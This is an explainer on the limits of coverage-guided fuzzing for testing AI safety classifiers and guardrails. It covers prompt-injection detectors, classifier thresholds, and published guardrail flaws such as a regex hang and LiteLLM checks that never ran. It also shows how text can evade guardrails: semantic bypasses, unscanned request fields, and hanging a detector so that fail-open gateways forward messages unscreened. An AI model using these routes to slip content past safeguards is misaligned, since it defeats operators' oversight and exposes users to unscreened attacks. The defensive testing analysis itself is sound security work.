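# What coverage-guided fuzzing can and cannot reveal about AI safety classifiers

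## How coverage-guided fuzzing works and what a guardrail consists of

Fuzzing is an automated way to test software. A tool called a fuzzer runs a program thousands or millions of times on generated inputs, many of them malformed, and records the inputs that make the program fail. A coverage-guided fuzzer also tracks which parts of the code each input reaches, keeps any input that reaches new code, and alters the inputs it has kept to make new ones. Developers mostly use coverage-guided fuzzing on software that reads complicated data from untrusted sources, such as video decoders, PDF readers and network libraries.

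Guardrails also read untrusted data. A guardrail is a program that screens the text going into or out of an AI model. One part of it, the safety classifier, checks whether a text is harmful or contains a prompt injection (text that someone has placed in an AI system's input to make it follow instructions its operator did not give). The classifier may be a set of fixed rules or a trained model. The rest of the guardrail is ordinary code that unpacks messages, cleans up text and acts on the classifier's result. This code can have bugs like any other software, so it is reasonable to fuzz a guardrail. But a fuzzing run that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because a guardrail can run normally and still wrongly return "safe".

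### From line noise to OSS-Fuzz

Fuzzing began as a project for Barton Miller's graduate operating-systems class at the University of Wisconsin–Madison in the autumn of 1988. It was the first item on the class project list, which the university still hosts. The idea came from a storm, when rain put stray characters on a dial-up line and they crashed basic UNIX programs. For *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) deliberately fed streams of random characters to 88 utilities on seven versions of UNIX. On each version for which they report totals, roughly a quarter to a third of the utilities crashed or hung.

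Miller and his co-authors scored each test as a crash, a hang or a success, and this scoring rule has lasted. They counted a test as a success if the program terminated normally, without checking whether its output was correct.

Purely random input rarely gets deep into a program. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of code that runs only when a 32-bit number equals 42, which a random guess has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a fuzzer in use by 2014, made deep code easier to reach by using coverage to find and build on inputs that made partial progress. It was not the first fuzzer to use coverage this way, but it was fast and easy to run, and it became a common baseline. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 32 fuzzing papers and found that 14 compared their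 results against AFL. LibFuzzer, from the LLVM compiler project, applies the same idea but runs in the same process as the program under test.

Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs such fuzzers continuously on open-source projects. Its early results included 17 vulnerabilities in the video library FFmpeg and 25 in PCRE2, a library for matching regular expressions, the text patterns that rule-based guardrails rely on (Google, 2017). The service now covers more than 1,300 projects, according to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*.

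People have always used fuzzing mainly to find memory errors. A program in C or C++ can read or write outside the memory it has reserved, and attackers can sometimes exploit this. These errors often cause a crash, which the operating system reports automatically.

### The fuzzing loop

A developer first writes a harness, a small program that passes a string of bytes from the fuzzer to the code under test. LLVM's *libFuzzer* documentation describes the harness as a single function that must tolerate any input, run fast, and behave the same way each time it gets the same bytes. The example harness in Google's *Atheris* (2026), a fuzzer for Python code, is about ten lines long.

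The fuzzer also needs seeds, sample inputs from which to start. For an image library these might be a few small image files; for a guardrail, a collection of ordinary and suspicious messages. Then the loop runs:

1. Choose a seed from the queue. For each stretch of code, AFL prefers the fastest and smallest input that reaches it, and skips most of the others.
2. Alter the seed at random: flip bits, add small numbers, delete or copy blocks, splice in pieces of another seed, insert words from a dictionary.
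3. Run the program on the result. Instrumentation, extra code that the compiler has inserted at every branch, records the route of execution.
4. Compare the record with those of all earlier runs. If it contains something new, add the altered input to the queue as a seed; otherwise throw it away.
5. If the program crashed, or exceeded its limit on time or memory, save the input to disk so that a developer can reproduce the failure.
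6. Go back to the first step, until someone stops the fuzzer or it reaches a set limit.

Step 4 depends on what counts as new. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, a description of the original AFL that its successor project still publishes (with a warning that it is rather outdated), gives the mechanism. Each block of code gets a random number at compile time. When execution passes from block $A$ to block $B$, the instrumentation adds one to a cell of a 64-kilobyte table, at position

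$$B \oplus \lfloor A/2 \rfloor,$$

where $\oplus$ is bitwise exclusive-or. Halving $A$ keeps the direction of travel: without it, $A \to B$ and $B \to A$ would land in the same cell. So AFL records transitions between blocks, which testers call edges, along with a coarse count of how often each one occurred. Two passes where there had only ever been one count as new behaviour. A loop that runs 48 times instead of 47 does not. And if an input produces only familiar edges and counts, AFL discards it, even when no earlier run had put them together in that order.

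A toy example from LLVM shows why the feedback helps. A function crashes only if its input begins with three particular characters, and it checks them one at a time. A blind guess at three bytes succeeds once in $256^3$ tries, about 16.8 million. With feedback, the first correct character opens a new branch, the fuzzer keeps that input, and only the next character remains to guess. If every alteration hit the right byte, three rounds of this would take about $3 \times 256 = 768$ tries. Real alterations scatter, and in LLVM's log the fuzzer reaches new code at runs 144, 157, 1,345 and 1,696 on its way to the crash. (LibFuzzer has some extra help here, since by default it also watches the values that the program compares.)

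The gain carries over to real programs. AFL++ reports a trial on the GNU tool patch, which applies lists of changes to files, starting from a dummy text file. Blind fuzzing reached 265 edges, while AFL's full method reached 2,597 with a comparable number of executions. AFL also built a change list with four separate parts, using only random edits and a record of which ones had reached new edges.

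Coverage guidance only helps when an input can reach new code before it triggers the bug. Google illustrates this with a program that decompresses its input and crashes if it finds a certain two-letter word. Almost any random edit to compressed data makes it undecodable, so the program rejects the input before checking for the word. In the published log, the fuzzer runs the program more than two million times without reaching a new branch. When a developer supplies a custom routine that decompresses the data, edits it and compresses it again, the fuzzer finds the crash in seconds. A guardrail that decodes text before applying its rules creates much the same obstacle.

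### Coverage and oracles

Code coverage is the share of a program's lines or branches that a set of inputs has executed. It is related to but separate from the table AFL uses to guide its fuzzing, and SRLabs' *Fuzzing Made Easy #8* (2026) warns against expecting the two to agree. If a line tests three conditions, line coverage counts it as covered even when the program only ever evaluated the first, so SRLabs recommends counting branches or smaller regions of code.

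Low coverage shows that a fuzzer has left much of the code untested. The media framework GStreamer had been in OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a GitHub researcher found 29 new vulnerabilities in it, and its fuzzers were reaching about 19% of its code. High coverage is much less informative, because a fuzzer can run faulty code many times without triggering the fault. GitHub describes a function that a fuzzer had executed 1,910 times without finding its division by zero, which occurs at exactly one value of one field. According to Anthropic, as PiunikaWeb (2026) reports, automated testing tools had run one faulty line in FFmpeg five million times, yet the flaw went unnoticed for 16 years. Klees and colleagues caution that covering more code may correlate only weakly with finding more bugs. This evidence comes from conventional code, where different behaviour usually means different branches.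 A trained model performs nearly the same arithmetic on every text, so there is even less for coverage to record.

A fuzzer also needs an oracle, the rule by which it decides that a run went wrong. Usually, a run counts as wrong if the program dies from a fatal signal, such as a memory fault. This rule misses some memory errors, because a program can overwrite a pointer with another valid address and finish with a wrong answer instead of crashing. Developers therefore compile in sanitizers, checks that stop the program when it makes a bad memory access. Manès and colleagues report that AddressSanitizer, the best known, slows a program by 73% on average. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) concentrated on memory errors partly because sanitizers make them easy to verify. The rule is simpler for Python code, where the fuzzer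 Atheris reports any exception that the program fails to catch.

An oracle can detect violations of any policy that a tester can check by observing the execution, not only crashes. OSS-Fuzz, for example, has also caught an arithmetic bug in the encryption library OpenSSL. But someone has to write the policy as code, and writing code that decides whether text is harmful is the problem the classifier exists to solve.

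The number of failing inputs is a poor measure of how many faults a program has, whether the program is a UNIX utility or a guardrail. Klees and colleagues fuzzed a small utility, cxxfilt, and collected 57,142 crashing inputs that AFL classified as distinct, but nine patches fixed all of them. The choice of seed can also affect the count as much as the choice of fuzzer. On another program, a variant of AFL found more than 1,000 crashing inputs from an empty seed and 24 from a small non-empty one.

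### One message through a guardrail

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarise a web page, and the application sends the whole request, including the page, through a guardrail. Not every product has every stage described below, but two well-documented products cover all of them between them. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to model providers, has a prompt-injection detector that uses regular expressions. Meta has a trained classifier, which its model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, describes in some detail.

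The guardrail first has to find the text in a request, which is a structured object with messages, tool calls, attachments and other fields. By default, OpenRouter's detector reads the text parts of every message and any tool-call arguments that arrive as strings. It does not inspect files, images or audio, and it forwards several other fields unscanned. OpenRouter lists the unscanned fields it knows of but says the list is not exhaustive.

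Next, the detector makes a normalised copy of each message, because people disguise phrases to get past it. In the copy, it removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters with plain ones and decodes common encodings. It scans both the copy and the original. The model still receives the original, apart from anything the guardrail later redacts, so the verdict may rest on a version of the message that the model never receives.

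Then the pattern rules run. If a rule matches, the system takes the action the operator chose, which can be to flag (record the match and let the message through), redact (replace the matching words) or block (reject the request). Blocking and redacting split the message into different segments before scanning, so they can give different results for the same text. OpenRouter itself calls the method "a filter, not a security boundary".

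A model-based classifier replaces the patterns with a learned score. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, short pieces of words that each correspond to a number. Meta's classifier accepts at most 512 tokens, which is a few hundred words of English. Meta recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning them in parallel, but whoever deploys the classifier has to make sure this happens.

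The model turns the tokens into two numbers, $z_b$ for "benign" and $z_m$ for "malicious", and a standard formula converts them into a probability:

$$p = \frac{e^{z_m}}{e^{z_b} + e^{z_m}}.$$

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documentation gives examples in which a harmless greeting scores 0.001 and a blunt injection scores 1.000. Real inputs can score anywhere in between, so someone has to choose a threshold. The wrapper described in *Prompt Guard 2*, a documentation page on Mozilla.ai's site, accepts a text whenever "benign" is the more likely class, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5.

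Moving the threshold to reduce false alarms makes the classifier miss more attacks, and vice versa. On Meta's private English test set, a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts catches 97.5% of attacks, up from 21.2% for the previous version. But attacks are rare in most traffic. If one message in a thousand is an attack, then out of 100,000 messages the classifier misses two or three of the 100 attacks and raises about 999 false alarms, all without any software fault.

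The figures also depend on what the test set counts as an attack. The wrapper's page reports 97.3% of attacks caught on one public data set, but an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, where 1 is perfect) of only 0.24 on another. The gap is probably due partly to the model's narrow target. Meta trained it to flag explicit attempts to override earlier instructions, and dropped a wider "injection" label because it had proved too broad to be useful.

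Last, the surrounding code acts on the score. It also needs a policy for when the model crashes or times out without returning a score. The guardrail can fail open, which lets the text through, or fail closed, which blocks it.

The stages of a guardrail run at very different speeds. Meta reports that its classifier takes 92.4 milliseconds to process a full 512 tokens on a data-centre graphics chip. In Google's log for the compression example, the fuzzer manages around 300,000 executions per second, so two million runs take about seven seconds. The same number of runs through Meta's classifier, one after another, would take more than two days. Batching would shorten that, but a tester who wants fuzzing speed has a good reason to replace the model with a dummy that returns a fixed score. Fuzzing with the dummy tests the rest of the guardrail but not the classifier's decisions.

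### Six kinds of failure

A guardrail can go wrong in at least six ways, which leave different traces.

| Failure | What happens | What the harness observes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crash | The guardrail stops on a fatal error or an uncaught exception | An abnormal end |
| Hang | The guardrail runs on far past any reasonable time | A time-out, if the limit is tight enough |
| Parsing error | The guardrail misreads the message's structure or encoding, and judges a different text from the one the model receives | An exception, or a normal verdict |
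| Text never scanned | Part of the message reaches the model without passing any check | A normal verdict |
| Semantic bypass | A text keeps its harmful meaning, and the classifier judges it safe | A normal verdict: "safe" |
| False alarm | The classifier judges a harmless text harmful | A normal verdict: "harmful" |

Even the top two rows need some attention from the tester. LibFuzzer's default time limit is 1,200 seconds per input, so a guardrail could take ten minutes on one message and still pass. If a guardrail catches its own exceptions and fails open, it returns an ordinary "safe" where it would otherwise have crashed, and the fuzzer reports nothing.

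In the lower rows the program terminates normally, which Miller and his co-authors counted as a success. A fuzzer could generate a text that the classifier wrongly labels "safe", find no new edges in the coverage record and discard the text. For each kind of failure, we therefore need to ask whether feedback from code coverage leads the search towards inputs that cause it, and whether the oracle would detect the failure if the fuzzer generated such an input.

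## What code coverage records when a classifier makes a decision

In a guardrail that consists entirely of pattern rules, each rule is an `if` statement that blocks the message if the text matches. The first input to match a given rule takes a branch that no earlier input has taken, so a coverage-guided fuzzer keeps it. A semantic bypass matches no rule. It takes the "no match" branch at every rule, just as a harmless question about train times does, so it adds no coverage and the fuzzer discards it.

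### A guardrail with ten branch outcomes

Suppose a small guardrail makes five checks in order. It first rejects any text over a length limit. It then tries three pattern rules, each with its own `if` statement, and blocks the text at the first match. Finally, a trained model scores the text, and the guardrail blocks it if the score reaches a threshold. Each check has two outcomes, so the code has ten branch outcomes.

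A harmless sentence passes every check and so covers five of the ten outcomes. Each of the other five ends the run, so a tester needs five more inputs, one for each.

| Input | Result | New outcomes | Total covered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless sentence | Allowed | 5 | 5 |
| Overlong text | Blocked by the length check | 1 | 6 |
| Text that matches rule 1 | Blocked by rule 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Text that matches rule 2 | Blocked by rule 2 | 1 | 8 |
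| Text that matches rule 3 | Blocked by rule 3 | 1 | 9 |
| Text with a high score | Blocked by the model | 1 | 10 |
| Harmful message that every check misses | Allowed | 0 | 10 |

To put this in symbols, let $c(x)$ be the set of outcomes that input $x$ covers, and $C$ the set that all earlier inputs have covered. The fuzzer keeps $x$ only if

$$c(x) \not\subseteq C.$$

Every text that this guardrail allows has the same $c(x)$, so once the fuzzer has run one allowed text, it will discard all the others, harmful or not. A stricter coverage measure that counts whole paths instead of branches would not help, because the program has only six possible paths and the first six inputs have taken all of them.

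Coverage also doesn't distinguish false alarms from correct detections. A cooking question that the model wrongly scores as harmful takes the same branch as a real attack that the model catches, so the fuzzer keeps only whichever comes first.

Five of the six inputs in the fuzzer's queue are now texts that the guardrail blocks. A small random edit to one of these will sometimes break the match that got it blocked, so the fuzzer may well generate semantic bypasses, perhaps many. But it discards each one, so it can't build on them. There are no intermediate steps to keep, unlike in LLVM's three-character example, where every input the fuzzer kept was one step closer to the crash.

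A common rule for when to stop fuzzing would also mislead the tester. SRLabs considers the available coverage of a typical program exhausted when the second half of a fuzzing run has added no new coverage. A fuzzer could meet this condition on the toy guardrail within minutes of finding its sixth input, and the tester would still know nothing about which harmful texts get through.

Ordinary software has a version of this problem, because a bug is sometimes missing code. Google's *Understanding Your Coverage Data* (2008) gives the example of a function that can report success, a fatal error or a recoverable error, and a program that handles only the first two. Tests for success and for a fatal error give 100% coverage. A test for the recoverable error adds no coverage and looks redundant, even though it exposes the bug. A semantic bypass likewise exposes a missing rule, and coverage only measures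 how inputs exercise the rules that exist.

### Where the toy example is too simple

Real guardrails contain loops over words, segments and messages, and AFL keeps an input if it changes how often a loop runs by a large enough amount. According to AFL++, only 10–30% of the inputs in a typical queue are there because they reached new edges, and the rest are there because they changed counts. A fuzzer might therefore keep a semantic bypass because it was longer than any earlier input, but it would also have kept a harmless message of the same length. This feedback leads the search towards unusual lengths, regardless of harm.

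The toy guardrail also gives each rule its own `if` statement. A programmer with fifty patterns would more likely put them in a list and loop over it. All fifty rules would then share one branch, and the first match on any of them would cover it. AFL's branch counts partly distinguish the rules, because the loop runs more times before matching a later rule. But AFL groups counts from four to seven together, so a match on the sixth rule looks the same as a match on the seventh.

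Even a rule with its own branch can have a lot of internal structure that code coverage doesn't measure. *How Well Are Regular Expressions Tested in the Wild?* (Wang and Stolee, 2018) points out that branch coverage requires only two test strings per regular expression, one that matches and one that doesn't. If a regular expression accepts either of two phrases, a tester can reach full branch coverage without trying the second.

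One proposed measure is finer than branch coverage. A program can turn most patterns into a finite automaton, a diagram of states with arrows that show where each character leads. A tester can then count how many states and arrows a set of strings has visited. The diagram for "one or more digits" has five states and seven arrows. The string "2" visits three states and two arrows, and adding "1001" raises the totals to four states and five arrows. Branch coverage would treat the second string as redundant, because both strings match.

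A fuzzer with this finer feedback could reward partial matches and so reach more of the rules. It would still get little guidance toward a semantic bypass, because a harmful message in words that no rule mentions gets about as far through the diagrams as a harmless message does.

### Decisions stored in weights

Some ordinary programs also keep their decisions in data. In a blog post about bugs that coverage fails to expose, the computer scientist Regehr discusses lookup tables, which programmers use to avoid repeating a calculation. A program gives a wrong answer whenever it reads a wrong entry, but it reads every entry with the same line of code, so branch coverage is the same whether the entry is right or wrong. The division bug in Intel's Pentium processor was an error of this kind.

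A trained model takes this much further. Consider a model with two input numbers and the score

$$s = 2x_1 - 3x_2,$$

which blocks when $s$ is above zero. The input $(2, 1)$ scores 1 and the input $(1, 1)$ scores −1, so the model blocks one and allows the other. In both cases, the computer performs two multiplications and a subtraction. If retraining changed the weight 2 to a 4, the second input would score 1 and the verdict would flip, without any change to the code.

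*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) makes this argument for neural networks in general. In its basic form, a network is a sequence of matrix multiplications, each followed by a simple operation on every number in the result. The code that does this may contain many branches, but many of them depend on the size of the matrices, which the network's architecture determines, so the route through it is mostly independent of the input's values. Different inputs will often run the same lines and take the same branches, yet produce interestingly different results. Odena and Goodfellow conclude that a tool like AFL may not find these differences, and their own fuzzer tracks the network's internal activity instead.

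Their claim is about tendencies ("mostly", "often"), and text can produce slightly more variation in coverage than a fixed-size image does. The number of tokens in a message affects the size of some matrices, so a very long or very short message might cause the code to take new branches. As with AFL's loop counts, though, the fuzzer would be responding to length.

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) tested 15 networks that classified images, steered cars or detected malware. For most of the networks, a single random input ran every line of code, and ten inputs were enough for all of them. The same ten inputs never scored above 34% on a measure of the networks' internal activity. The paper also reported thousands of inputs that the networks handled wrongly, including malware that a classifier judged harmless. A malware detector does much the same job as a safety classifier, so these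 results come close to showing directly that tests can run all of a classifier's code even though it misses many of the things it should detect.

Pei and colleagues counted only lines of Python, so their coverage figures leave out any branches in the compiled libraries that do most of a network's arithmetic. Their result shows that Python coverage fills up almost immediately. The argument that compiled code behaves similarly rests on Odena and Goodfellow's reasoning about matrix sizes.

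### The comparison with the threshold

After the model returns its score, ordinary code compares it with the threshold, which creates a branch. A fuzzer can therefore discover that some text scores above the threshold and some below it. Once it has found one example of each, further inputs add no new coverage at that branch.

Some fuzzers also track the values that a program compares, but libFuzzer and Atheris do not do this for fractions, which is how a model's scores are expressed. With a threshold of 0.5, they therefore cannot distinguish a text that scored 0.49 from one that scored 0.01. LLVM's *SanitizerCoverage*, the documentation for the instrumentation that libFuzzer relies on, describes comparison functions that accept only whole numbers. Google's (2020) account of Atheris, which fuzzes Python code, describes reporting comparisons of bytes, text and integers, but does not mention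 fractions.

Using whole numbers would not make it much easier. LibFuzzer has an optional setting, the value profile, that counts how many binary digits differ between the two numbers in a comparison and treats a new count as new coverage. According to LLVM, this can halve the fuzzer's speed and make its collection of inputs several times larger. The count is also only a rough guide to how far apart the numbers are. For example, 7 and 8 differ in four binary digits (0111 and 1000), while 0 and 8 differ in only one.

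### When the decision happens in native code

In a guardrail written in Python, the fuzzer often can't observe the code that makes the decision. Atheris instruments Python bytecode, the instructions that the Python interpreter runs. But Python matches regular expressions with an engine written in C, as its *Regular expression HOWTO* explains, and Hugging Face's *Tokenizers documentation* describes widely used tokenizers written in Rust. The model's arithmetic usually runs in compiled libraries too. Unless the tester has instrumented this native code, the fuzzer observes only that the program called it and got a result back.

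This makes even the pattern rules hard to reach. LibFuzzer solved LLVM's three-character example because each character had its own branch. In an uninstrumented pattern engine, a partial match adds no coverage. If a rule looks for a fixed phrase of 20 lower-case letters, a blind guess has about one chance in $2 \times 10^{28}$ ($26^{20}$) of matching it. In practice, a tester would supply the phrase in a seed or a dictionary. Atheris also has an option, which Google still labels experimental, to instrument pattern checks. The tester has to switch it on before the program compiles its patterns.

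A tester can instead compile the native code with instrumentation. The security company Trail of Bits shows how to do this for one Python package, and warns that a later update can silently replace the instrumented version with an ordinary one. The fuzzer may not report the change. Atheris stops with an error if its first two runs produce no coverage at all, but a guardrail's Python code will normally produce some even if the native engine is no longer instrumented.

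Instrumenting the engine and the tokenizer helps find memory errors in them but is much less useful for finding missed detections. Python translates each pattern into a list of small instructions, which the engine carries out. The same C code can therefore compare a character for any of the rules, which makes the rules data, like the entries in Regehr's table. New edges in the engine reflect new kinds of matching operation. Loop counts may give the fuzzer a rough measure of progress, since a longer partial match can mean more repetitions, but only of progress towards matching a rule. In the libraries that run the model, the branches again depend on matrix sizes.

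### Finding the parts that no test has reached

Coverage is much more useful for showing which parts of a guardrail nobody has tested. OpenRouter's detector, for example, has separate layers for misspelled phrases, encoded text and disguised letters, and it treats tool call arguments differently from message text. If a team tested a detector like this only with plain English messages, a coverage report would show that the decoders had never decoded anything. If the team had only set it to block, the redaction code would also be uncovered.

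SRLabs describes the same situation in file parsers. A parser might accept three formats while the seeds contain only one, and random edits are unlikely to turn one format into another valid one. The tester can fix this by adding a seed for each missing format. If the uncovered code depends on a setting that the harness never turns on, the tester has to change the harness. SRLabs recommends ranking the gaps by risk, starting with code that processes untrusted input, and doesn't aim for 100% coverage. It considers 70–85% line coverage a reasonable baseline for a mature project and 50–70% branch coverage typical.

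Pattern-matching rules often go untested, at least in open-source Java. When Wang and Stolee ran the test suites of 1,225 projects, the tests reached only 16.8% of the 18,426 places where the code matched text against a pattern. Of the patterns the tests reached, 72.7% received only matching strings or only non-matching ones, though even a minimal test needs one of each.

A rule that has never matched anything may be unable to match what its author intended. Wang and Stolee mention a bug report about a pattern in a plugin for Maven, a tool for building Java software. The pattern was apparently meant to find two numbers with a point between them, but it lacked a backslash, so it looked for the letter "d" after the point. Any test that tried to make it match an ordinary number like 1.0 would have failed. In a guardrail, the same mistake would produce a rule that looks fine in the source code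 but never blocks the phrase it was meant to catch.

In *Test Coverage*, the software developer Fowler recommends using coverage to find untested code and then asking whether it is a worry. He quotes the testing specialist Brian Marick, who argues that if coverage reveals a weakness in a set of tests, the tests probably have other weaknesses that coverage can't reveal. For example, if nobody has tested a guardrail's decoder, probably nobody has carefully tested its model on paraphrases either.

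Coverage can also guide a fuzzer through several layers of parsing, one at a time, because each layer has its own code. A request to an AI model might contain a list of messages, one of which includes a tool call whose arguments are a second structured object packed into a string. Random bytes would fail at the first bracket, but AFL++ explains how a dictionary of basic symbols and keywords helps a fuzzer get further. By combining these at random and following the coverage feedback, AFL has reconstructed much of the grammar of languages such as JavaScript and SQL.

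Decoders slow a fuzzer down by different amounts. Compression stopped the fuzzer completely in Google's example. Base64, a common way of writing data as plain letters and digits, is less of an obstacle because changing one character affects at most two bytes of the decoded text. Checksums are harder to get past. SRLabs notes that a tester can supply a seed with a valid checksum and reach the code behind it, but nearly every edit to that seed will then fail the check. The coverage report will show that code as covered even though the fuzzer has tested it with almost no inputs besides the seed.

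A coverage report also can't list code that doesn't exist. If a guardrail includes a function for scanning tool-call arguments and no test has run it, the report lists the function as uncovered. But there may be no code for scanning the fields that OpenRouter's detector forwards unscanned, so coverage could reach 100% while the text in those fields goes to the model unchecked.

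## Crashes, hangs and unscanned text in published guardrail software

Security researchers and developers have published a handful of defects in guardrails and in AI gateways, the servers that pass requests between applications, models and tools. Many guardrails run inside these gateways. Only one of the projects below, from IBM, documents coverage-guided fuzzing of its own code. None of the other reports mentions finding a defect with a fuzzer, and in several cases the software ran normally but let text through unscreened.

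### Fuzzing a gateway's parsers

ContextForge is IBM's open-source gateway for AI agents that call outside tools. IBM's *Fuzz Testing* describes Atheris harnesses for three of the gateway's parsers, which read JSONPath (a notation for picking out parts of a structured document), JSON-RPC (the message format in which an agent requests a tool) and configuration files. The developers also wrote 51 tests with Hypothesis, a Python library that generates random inputs and checks a condition the developer has stated. Those tests cover JSONPath, JSON-RPC and the schemas that define which values each field may hold.

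This code consists of parsers and validators, none of which decide whether a text is harmful, so the results have no bearing on whether any classifier classifies text correctly.

The function that validates JSON-RPC messages crashed whenever a message was valid JSON but not a dictionary (a set of named fields), such as the number zero or an empty list. It looked up a field by name without first checking that the message was a dictionary. IBM's published example of this failure comes from a Hypothesis test, which doesn't use coverage feedback, and the input is so short that random generation would quickly find something like it. The case is therefore good evidence for testing parsers with odd inputs but weak evidence for coverage guidance.

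The fix IBM lists is a type check that the developers added to the tests, which now pass only dictionaries to the function. The published test also treats this kind of exception as expected. IBM mentions no change to the function itself. If there was none, the function still crashes on the number zero and the tests no longer report it. The crash may be harmless if other code rejects such messages first, but a clean test run would not show whether that happens.

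IBM also found schemas that accepted more than the developers had expected, such as an empty string for the authentication type or a tool with no description of its inputs. Accepting a bad value doesn't cause a crash, so someone had to decide what the schema should reject before this could count as a bug.

Some of the other tests have weak oracles. IBM's example test for database injection sends hostile text to the gateway and passes if the reply has any of five status codes. Two of these mean success, and another means the server rejected the login. IBM notes that login failures are expected when its security tests run in isolation, so this test can pass without any hostile text reaching the database code.

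Three web searches and a search of research preprints found no published work that runs a coverage-guided fuzzer on a prompt-injection detector and reports wrong verdicts. Companies may well run such tests privately, so this is only weak evidence that nobody has tried. Doubts about coverage guidance therefore rest on how the software works and on experiments with other kinds of neural network, rather than on a direct trial on a detector.

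### A pattern match that never finishes

The guardrails-detectors component of OpenShift AI, Red Hat's platform for running AI models, scans text for patterns. In July 2026 Red Hat disclosed a flaw in it, listed in the public catalogue of software flaws as CVE-2026-15154. A request to the detector can name a built-in pattern or supply a new regular expression, and some regular expressions keep Python's matching engine running indefinitely. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-15154 guardrails-detectors* (2026), the detector passed any new expression straight to that engine, with no limit on its complexity or running time.

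The cause is catastrophic backtracking. Python's engine tries one way of fitting the pattern to the text, and if it gets stuck, it goes back to its last choice and tries the next option. This is usually quick. But certain patterns can divide the same stretch of text into groups in many different ways, and if the match fails at the very end, the engine tries every division before it gives up. Three characters can form consecutive groups in four ways (3, 2+1, 1+2 and 1+1+1), and each further character doubles the number, so $n$ characters give

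$$2^{n-1}$$

divisions. At ten million attempts per second, 30 characters would take about 54 seconds, 40 characters about 15 hours, and 50 characters nearly two years.

Each stuck match occupies one worker, a process that handles requests. The detector's standard image starts four workers, so four stuck requests stop the detector altogether.

Red Hat credits the discovery to an internal security audit, Project Glasswing (Mythos), rather than to a fuzzer. "Mythos" presumably refers to Anthropic's Claude Mythos model. The faulty code had never appeared in a numbered release of guardrails-detectors, but OpenShift AI takes the component directly from its main development branch. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-15154* rates the flaw as moderate, at 6.5 out of 10. An attacker would need access to an adjacent network, because users normally reach the detector only through another program, such as Red Hat's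 orchestrator. By August 11, *CVE-2026-15154* in the NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, listed unaffected builds for three versions of OpenShift AI.

A fuzzer could have found this flaw only if the harness let it generate the pattern as well as the message. The obvious test, which keeps the patterns fixed and varies the messages, would never trigger it. Coverage wouldn't help much either, because any custom pattern, even a single ordinary word, runs the same lines of Python as a disastrous one. The fuzzer would have to find a disastrous pattern more or less by chance, perhaps with a dictionary of regular-expression symbols. It would then report the hang, since a match that takes years exceeds libFuzzer's default limit of 20 minutes. The flaw is easier to find by reading the code, because the reader only needs to notice that the detector accepts patterns from outside and sets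 no time limit.

A guardrail can also avoid catastrophic backtracking by using an engine that tracks all possible matches at once as it reads the text, much like a finite automaton. The running time for a given pattern then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the text. The Rust guardrail library cerberust is advertised as having an engine that is immune to catastrophic backtracking.

### When the check does not answer

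A stuck detector returns no verdict, so the program that called it must handle the message without one. Red Hat says CVE-2026-15154 can stop the whole AI service from answering if the orchestrator fails closed, or let messages reach the model unscreened if it fails open. The 6.5 rating reflects only the loss of service, with a high impact on availability and none on integrity.

TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview* documents the settings that one commercial gateway offers.

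| Setting | If the guardrail finds a violation | If the guardrail fails or times out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enforce | Block | Block |
| Enforce But Ignore On Error | Block | Let through |
| Audit | Let through and log | Let through |

TrueFoundry recommends starting with Audit, switching to Enforce But Ignore On Error once the results look right, and using Enforce for strict compliance. According to an older version of its documentation, the gateway continued by default after a guardrail error.

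If a detector with Red Hat's flaw ran behind a gateway set to Enforce But Ignore On Error, a request that hung one of the detector's four workers would still reach the model. The gateway would wait until its time limit, count the timeout as an error and forward the request, and the user would get an ordinary answer a little late. The worker would stay stuck, leaving one fewer to check other users' messages. Once all four were stuck, every later message would also time out, and the gateway would forward them all unscreened until someone restarted the detector.

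Other products refuse unchecked requests by default. LangWatch's gateway refuses a request if no verdict arrives within five seconds. An operator can make it fail open instead, in which case it marks each request that it lets through unchecked. In LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard*, which describes how to connect one outside guardrail to the LiteLLM gateway, failing closed is also the default and failing open is an option.

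The argument for failing open is that an outage at a guardrail provider shouldn't take down the whole application. If outages are unrelated to message content, failing open lets few attacks through unscreened. In a service that receives a million messages a day, one in a thousand of them an attack, a guardrail that fails at random on one message in a thousand would let through about one unscreened attack a day. A classifier that catches 97.5% of attacks, the rate Meta reports on its own test set, would miss about 25 a day.

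Failing open is riskier if the content of a message can cause the failure, because an attacker can then write a message that goes unscreened. Fuzzing is well suited to finding out whether this is possible. A guardrail that fails open lets through any message that crashes or hangs its detector, so an ordinary crash report is a safety finding, and fuzzing doesn't require an oracle to judge whether the message is harmful.

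The fuzzer will record the hang if the harness calls the detector directly. A harness that sends messages to the gateway instead gets a normal response after a few seconds, so the fuzzer reports nothing unless the tester has set its time limit below the gateway's.

### Checks that never started

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway from BerriAI that forwards requests to many model providers. Operators can switch on checks such as a list of banned keywords and a content filter from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Because of a flaw, CVE-2026-12797, neither of these checked ordinary chat requests.

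Eric-c (2026) traces the cause through the source code in *litellm <= 1.82.5 Incorrect Authorization (CWE-863)*. Before forwarding a request, LiteLLM calls a function, known as a hook, for each check and passes it a label for the type of request. Both hooks tested whether the label was "completion", but the gateway labelled chat requests "acompletion" (the "a" presumably stands for "asynchronous"). The test therefore failed for every chat request, and the hooks returned without scanning anything.

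VulDB's *BerriAI litellm Completions banned_keywords.py async_pre_call_hook authorization* (2026), the official record of the flaw, lists versions 1.82.0 to 1.82.5 as affected and names no fixed version. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-12797*, administrators believe their blocklist and content-safety checks are active, but no validation runs. Red Hat calls this a "confidence/integrity-of-controls problem" and scores it at 4.3, well below the score it gave the hang in its own detector.

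A fuzzer that detects only crashes would have missed this flaw no matter how long it ran, because the hook returned normally and the gateway forwarded the request.

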